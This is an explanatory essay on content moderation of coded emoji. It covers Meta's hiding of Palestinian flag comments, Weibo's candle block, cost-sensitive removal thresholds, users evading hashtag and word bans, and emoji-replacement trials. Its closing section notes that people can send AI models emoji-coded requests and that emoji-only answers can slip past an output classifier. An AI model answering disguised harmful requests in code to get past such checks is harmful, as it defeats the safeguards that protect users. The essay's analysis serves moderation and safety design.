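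In October 2023, shortly after the war in Gaza began, The Intercept reported that Instagram had hidden a comment consisting of three Palestinian flag emoji. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company was hiding comments with the flag in contexts it considered offensive, but didn't specify the contexts. The flag can express grief, solidarity or national identity under a news story, but it can be a taunt under a post about murdered Israelis.

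A lower threshold may have contributed. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Meta normally hid comments when its software was at least 80% certain they were hostile. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for the Palestinian territories. At 25%, even a well-calibrated system would hide some comments that had a 75% chance of being acceptable. The report didn't establish what score the three flags had received, so the connection is a guess.

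Chinese censorship of the candle emoji is different, because the block worked as intended. The social network Weibo has restricted the emoji around 4 June, the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, when people use it to mourn the dead. News organisations reported another block in July 2017, after the dissident and Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo died in custody. The same restriction would have affected someone posting a candle in memory of a grandmother.

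The filter correctly identified the meaning of the candle for Liu, so the censor would count only the grandmother's candle as a false positive. Under any standard that protects peaceful mourning, both are false positives. A more accurate classifier would only make the censor's rule more effective.

### From individual cases to error rates

A case report can establish that a failure happened, and sometimes where in the system it happened. The Board questioned Meta directly, so its decision includes details that an outside test of the classifier could not have uncovered, such as the routing fault. In response to journalists' reports about the Palestinian flag emoji, Meta also confirmed that it was hiding some comments containing it.

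The two missed posts can't give an error rate, because the total they came from is unknown and the Board chose them to examine emoji as coded language. They reached the Board only because people understood the insult, reported it and kept appealing. An insult that only a small group recognised would be unlikely to get that far. Reports of wrongful blocking are also selective, since a user may not notice that a comment is hidden, and a journalist is more likely to write about a blocked national flag than about a fruit seller's blocked eggplant emoji.

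Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produce on Facebook and Instagram each quarter. Since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million, there could still be a great many mistakes. The figure also doesn't cover violating content that Meta failed to remove. Social Media Today, a trade publication, also points out that a company that removes far less content will make fewer wrongful removals.

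Meta measures precision by having people label samples, sometimes with two labellers and a third to settle disagreements. This is much better evidence than a collection of complaints, but the labellers can share the original reviewers' misunderstandings. If both mistake a flag for an insult, the wrongful removal counts as correct.

A platform-wide rate can also mask a serious problem with one symbol. Meta says that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, but that its error rate was otherwise consistent. If Instagram wrongly removed a million comments for containing a Palestinian flag, that would be 0.001% of 100 billion pieces of content. If it hid them instead, they might not count as removals.

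## Choosing between suspicion of a symbol and letting it pass

Every classifier tested so far misses some coded posts and flags some harmless ones, so a platform has to decide which mistake it would rather make. A short formula gives the answer once someone has decided how bad each mistake is.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so removal costs (1 − *p*) × c_FP on average. Leaving it up costs *p* × c_FN on average. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice when:

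*p* > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives this threshold and credits it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If they are equally bad, it is 50%. If missing a violation is four times as bad as removing an acceptable post, it drops to 20%. If the wrongful removal is nine times as bad as the miss, it rises to 90%.

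*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the rule needs accurate probabilities, not just scores that rank posts. A classifier's probabilities can be accurate for posts in general but poor for posts with a peach emoji, so a platform should check them separately for each symbol it worries about.

A classifier can become useless when one kind of error is weighted far more heavily than the other. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applied the rule to software that looked for malicious edits. When wrongly flagging a good edit counted as more than 30 times as bad as missing a malicious one, the best threshold was the maximum score of 1, and the classifier could no longer usefully separate good edits from malicious ones.

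### A million posts with one emoji

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million posts contain a certain emoji and 2% of them break the rules. A rule that removes every post with the emoji takes down all 20,000 violating posts along with 980,000 acceptable ones. Ignoring the emoji leaves all 20,000 violations up. A classifier with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts removes 18,000 violations and 49,000 acceptable posts, so about 27% of the posts it removes break the rules.

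In the table below, each wrongful removal adds 1 penalty point. The last three columns give the total penalty if each missed violation adds 1, 10 or 1,000 points.

| Choice | Violations missed | Acceptable posts removed | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the emoji | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Use the classifier | 2,000 | 49,000 | 51,000 | 69,000 | 2,049,000 |
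| Blanket rule | 0 | 980,000 | 980,000 | 980,000 | 980,000 |

Ignoring the emoji does the least harm if a miss is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The classifier does the least harm if a miss is between about 2.7 and 465 times as bad, and the blanket rule does the least harm above that. A platform that has only a keyword filter must choose between ignoring the emoji and the blanket rule, and the blanket rule does less harm only if a miss is more than 49 times as bad.

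People may reasonably object to adding up harms like this. It assumes that enough deleted jam recipes would be as bad as one abused child, and nobody knows how to compare the two. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) suggests an alternative that avoids this comparison. The platform requires its software to be at least as precise as human moderators, then catches as many violations as it can while meeting that standard. This is easier to agree on, but it ignores severity, so the software would have to be as precise in flagging a mildly rude joke as in flagging an attempt to groom a child.

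### Base rates for real emoji

The result in that example depends heavily on the invented 2%, and real figures are scarce. The best available come from Zhou and colleagues, who had GPT-4o label 1,000 tweets per emoji and sorted the emoji into three bands. The last column of the table shows how much worse a miss must be than a wrongful removal before a blanket rule is better than doing nothing.

| Share of tweets that were offensive | Typical emoji | Break-even cost of a miss |
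|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | Eggplant, rat, pile of poo, middle finger | Less than 2.3 times |
| 20% to 30% | Mostly faces showing negative feelings | 2.3 to 4 times |
| Under 20% | Mostly positive or neutral emoji | More than 4 times |

A ratio of 2.3 is weaker evidence for banning the eggplant emoji than it seems, because the percentages include tweets that merely contain a swear word, and the emoji often had little to do with the offence. GPT-4 classified what each emoji contributed to a set of offensive tweets and labelled few as offensive in themselves. It labelled most as making the offence stronger or milder, or as unrelated to it.

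Chance is a smaller problem, since a sample of 1,000 tweets puts a share of 30% within about three percentage points.

Human labels give a much lower rate for hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* estimated that 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, based on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 that trained native speakers labelled. At that rate, if an emoji is no more common in hateful tweets than in others, removing every tweet that contains it makes sense only if leaving up a hateful tweet is at least about 340 times as bad as removing one that isn't hateful.

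### How people respond to a ban

These calculations also assume that people keep using the same symbol after a platform bans it. Instagram's 2015 block on searches for the eggplant emoji shows how quickly people can change what they use. According to The Guardian's *Instagram ban on emoji has sexters searching for fruity alternatives*, some users began using the banana emoji to direct people to eggplant pictures. By July, Refinery29 (2015) reported that a search for one eggplant still found nothing, but a search for two in a row worked.

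Researchers have measured this kind of response most carefully for hashtags. In 2012 Instagram restricted tags that promoted eating disorders, and users responded by misspelling them. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.4 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 and found 672 variants of 17 original tags. The share of posts containing a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the restrictions than before. The researchers found no significant change over a similar period on Twitter, which hadn't restricted the tags.

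The comparison with Twitter is good evidence that the ban caused much of the increase, though the Twitter sample had only 4,043 tweets. The Instagram figures may be somewhat distorted because the researchers couldn't search for many of the banned tags and had to find posts through other tags.

Stewart and colleagues also measured how far each variant was from the original by counting the letters someone would have to add, delete or replace. "Thyghgapp" is two changes away from "thighgap", for example. Variants moved further from the originals over time, and newcomers to the community used the most extreme ones. Some of these newcomers may have been old members who opened new accounts after Instagram banned them.

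An earlier study of these communities, *Thyghgapp*, raised the possibility that the ban had made things worse. As *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) summarises it, people used the new variants more often than the old tags, and posts with the variants expressed more vulnerability and were more likely to encourage self-harm. But the people in the worst condition may have been the most determined to find the new tags, so this doesn't prove that the ban made anyone more ill.

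Tags aren't even necessary. *Beyond the hashtag* reports that people could find this material in posts with no tags at all.

Emoji are even harder to ban than misspelled words because nearly all coded emoji also have innocent uses. Few people write "thyghgapp" by accident, so blocking it harms hardly anyone outside pro-eating disorder communities. But *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) notes that these communities also take over innocent terms, such as the tag for the singer Ed Sheeran, because a platform can't block them without blocking everyone else who uses them.

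The harm from a ban can therefore continue after most of its benefit has gone. In the invented example, the blanket rule removes 20,000 violating posts in its first month. Suppose half of the remaining rule-breakers switch to another symbol each month, while ordinary use stays the same. In the fourth month, the ban removes 2,500 violating posts and still removes 980,000 acceptable ones. A miss would now have to be 392 times as bad as a wrongful removal to justify the ban, up from 49. Ordinary users might also stop using the emoji, which would reduce removals but deprive them of a harmless way of expressing themselves.

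Switching has a drawback for the people who do it, because their readers have to learn the new code. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, found that heavier coding made messages harder to detect but also harder to understand, although they tested language models, not people. The drawback seems to have been small on Instagram, at least, where Stewart and colleagues found that posts with more extreme misspellings got slightly more likes.

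Katie Harbath, a former head of public policy at Facebook, told Popular Science that if platforms banned emoji altogether, people would go back to coded words.

### When a ban may still be worth it

Banning a symbol does little harm when nearly every use of it is a violation, as with a custom emoji that a hate group uploads and only its members use. If the group soon draws another one, that may not matter much, since the platform can ban it too with little harm to anyone else.

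Reddit's bans on whole communities are the best evidence for acting where harmful use is concentrated. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* describes a study of several hate communities that Reddit closed in 2015. Members who remained active on the site reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%. That figure excludes people who moved to other sites, where they may have carried on as before. Trujillo and Rosenblatt (2021), in *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, examined 15 banned Reddit communities and found that bans affected some groups and some members much more than others.

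Doing nothing also has risks. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok and concluded that weaker moderation, as on X, allowed groups that promoted anorexia to become more extreme. The platforms also attract different users, so moderation may not explain the whole difference. This finding is compatible with the Instagram research, because blocking individual words may fail even where removing harmful posts and accounts helps.

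Severe harm can justify a ban at a much lower base rate. If missing a violation is 999 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold base rate is 0.1%. Even then, a platform should ask how many violations the ban would prevent, because people strongly motivated to cause severe harm will also be strongly motivated to find another symbol.

Any list of banned symbols needs maintenance. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* concerned three Instagram posts with symbols that hate groups often use but that also have other meanings. The Board recommended that Meta regularly audit its list, remove symbols that no longer meet its criteria, and build a system to detect sudden increases in wrongful removals linked to a symbol. In *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations*, Meta labelled the last recommendation "assessing feasibility", which isn't a commitment to build the system.

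### Options between banning and ignoring

Human review is the intermediate option with the most evidence behind it, although most of that evidence concerns written hate speech. One small trial has tested emoji replacement. Nobody seems to have published a trial of second-signal rules, prompts to reconsider or user-set filters for coded emoji.

A classifier that is too inaccurate to remove posts by itself can still be used to choose which posts people should check. In the study of 540,000 tweets, about half of the hateful ones were in the 3.2% that the best classifiers scored highest. Among typical tweets, reviewers who read that top 3.2% would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read at random.

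The same researchers simulated a system in which moderators reviewed the tweets that seemed most hateful and had attracted the most early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the system prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful English tweets would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. That is affordable, but posts whose only hateful element is a coded emoji might rank too low for moderators to review.

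Reviewers also need context, but Harbath told Popular Science that they often see only a single post or message. In the invented example, checking the classifier's 67,000 flags at 30 seconds each would take about 560 hours, and reading the surrounding conversations would take much longer.

Review can also be unfair. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) warns that if software sends mixed-language posts to reviewers more often, the delays will fall mainly on the communities that write this way.

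A platform can choose to act on an emoji only when something else in the post or account is suspicious, as Meta does under its rule on sexual solicitation.

Requiring a second signal can make a rule much more precise. In the invented set of a million posts, suppose that 60% of the violating posts ask for a private photo, but only 1% of the acceptable ones do. A rule that requires both the emoji and the request removes 12,000 violating posts and 9,800 acceptable ones. This raises precision from 2% to 55%, but misses 8,000 violating posts. People who learn the rule can also put the emoji in one message and the request in the next, so a platform would have to look for the second signal across the whole conversation.

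An updated glossary of codes is easy to give to a language model or a human reviewer, but it has to cover a symbol's different meanings. The entry for the skull emoji, for example, should include both death and laughter. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (2026) argues that moderation systems that give each emoji one fixed emotional score will misread irony, and that these mistakes will fall more heavily on people who write in a second language or a dialect.

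Zhou and colleagues' work on emoji replacement offers some indirect support for glossaries. A version of GPT-4o with notes on how people use particular emoji in offensive tweets did better than one without. But the version with notes also worked in several steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much the notes contributed.

Zhou and colleagues' system first decides whether a tweet is offensive, then judges what each emoji adds. It suggests a milder replacement for any emoji that causes or strengthens the offence, then writes an explanation for the user. The tweet's words are supposed to stay the same.

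The researchers tested the system on 200 offensive tweets. Twenty annotators from the online research service Prolific rated the originals and the edited versions in random order, from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive). The average rating was 3.00 for the originals and 2.58 for the edited versions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace offensive emoji without the extra steps, the average was 2.94, and the difference from the originals was small enough that it could be chance.

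| Type of offence | Change in average rating | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic | −0.94 | Yes |
| Violence and abuse | −0.60 | Yes |
| Sexual content and gender | −0.38 | Yes |
| Political and social | −0.23 | No |
| Personal attacks | −0.05 | No |

The improvement came mostly from tweets that were only mildly offensive to begin with. When a tweet's words were openly abusive, changing the emoji made little difference.

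The result for sexual tweets is also hard to interpret. The full system reduced the share of these tweets in which annotators saw an emoji standing for a body part by 15 percentage points, while the simple instruction didn't reduce it. Yet both lowered the offensiveness rating by 0.38, so removing the suggestive emoji may not have caused the drop. The breakdown by tweet type is also rough, with only around 40 tweets of each type.

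Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would accept the suggestions. A platform that replaced emoji without asking would change what people said and might hide evidence from a recipient. For example, replacing the eggplant in a harasser's message with a smiley would make the message look friendlier, but the harasser would be just as dangerous to meet.

Instead of removing a post, a platform could show the user a suggested replacement before they post and let them decide whether to use it. An unnecessary prompt does so little harm that a platform can use one even when a violation is too unlikely to justify removal. Suppose that an unnecessary prompt is one-fiftieth as bad as a wrongful removal, that a missed violation is as bad as a wrongful removal, and that a prompt changes the mind of one violating poster in ten. Removal then makes sense when the probability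 of a violation is above 50%, and a prompt makes sense above about 17%. The one in ten is a guess, and drug sellers are unlikely to reconsider because of a prompt.

In Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), Stevie Chancellor, one of the Instagram researchers, similarly suggests letting people search for the tags but showing them links to organisations that can help. The researchers hadn't tested this idea.

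User-set filters, such as Instagram's Hidden Words, are well suited to blocking unwanted abuse. They do nothing to stop a drug sale that both sides want, and when an adult is manipulating a child, the child may not know there is anything to filter.

### Public posts, children's chats and AI models

The same emoji can require different responses in different settings, because the harm from a mistake and the available actions vary. In the following invented example, a message with a peach emoji has a 10% chance of breaking the rules in each setting.

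| Setting | Possible action | Cost of a miss compared with needless action | Threshold | Response at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public post by an adult | Remove it | Equal | 50% | Leave it up |
| Adult's private message to a child | Have a trained person review the chat | 99 times as bad | 1% | Review it |
| Request to an AI model | Ask what the user means | 19 times as bad | 5% | Ask |

A high threshold for removal is usually justified for public posts, because most uses of a popular emoji are harmless and readers can report the harmful ones. A platform can lower the threshold where the evidence is stronger, as when monkey emoji appear under a footballer's photo just after a missed penalty.

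Private chats with minors need a much lower threshold for human review, because a missed case can lead to lasting harm and the child may never report it. But treating particular symbols as suspicious protects children only weakly. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. Roblox replaces forbidden text with hash signs, and users responded by rewording their messages or splitting them up. One user who couldn't ask another for a phone number sent "numbe" and then "r".

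Many of the worst conversations contained few forbidden words. Someone would ask a child's age, then ask to talk on another app, and each question could pass as ordinary friendliness. This supports Mgqoboka's argument that child protection should focus on the harm instead of the emoji, since a request to move to another app is a warning sign with or without a peach emoji.

Reading whole conversations doesn't solve the problem by itself. The best of the four language models that Kaushik and Hasan tested, GPT-OSS-120B, judged blocks of 50 messages with a precision of 31% and a recall of 71%. More than two-thirds of its flags were wrong. A human reviewer could cope with that, but it would be unacceptable if each flag led to an automatic ban or a call to a child's parents. Kaushik and Hasan recommend fast filters with updated slang lists for everyone, and slower checks of whole conversations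 for users whose messages the software has repeatedly blocked. That would save a lot of computing, but it would miss a careful adult who never triggers the first filter.

These results come from chats on public game servers, and the transcription software had trouble with emoticons. Private messages could be worse, since no other players are watching. The study also can't show how often people used emoji as a code.

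When an AI model receives an emoji in a request, it hasn't yet produced anything harmful. If someone asks for "a caption for my 🍑 photo", the model can ask what is in the photo or write a caption about fruit. A needless question takes the user a few seconds to answer, but refusing every request with a peach would turn away fruit sellers, and other users could still try a different emoji.

A classifier that checks the model's answer can catch some coded requests, because instructions for making a drug are usually easier to recognise than a request for them written in emoji. Checking the answer alone doesn't help if the answer is in emoji too, so the classifier needs to see the request and the answer together.
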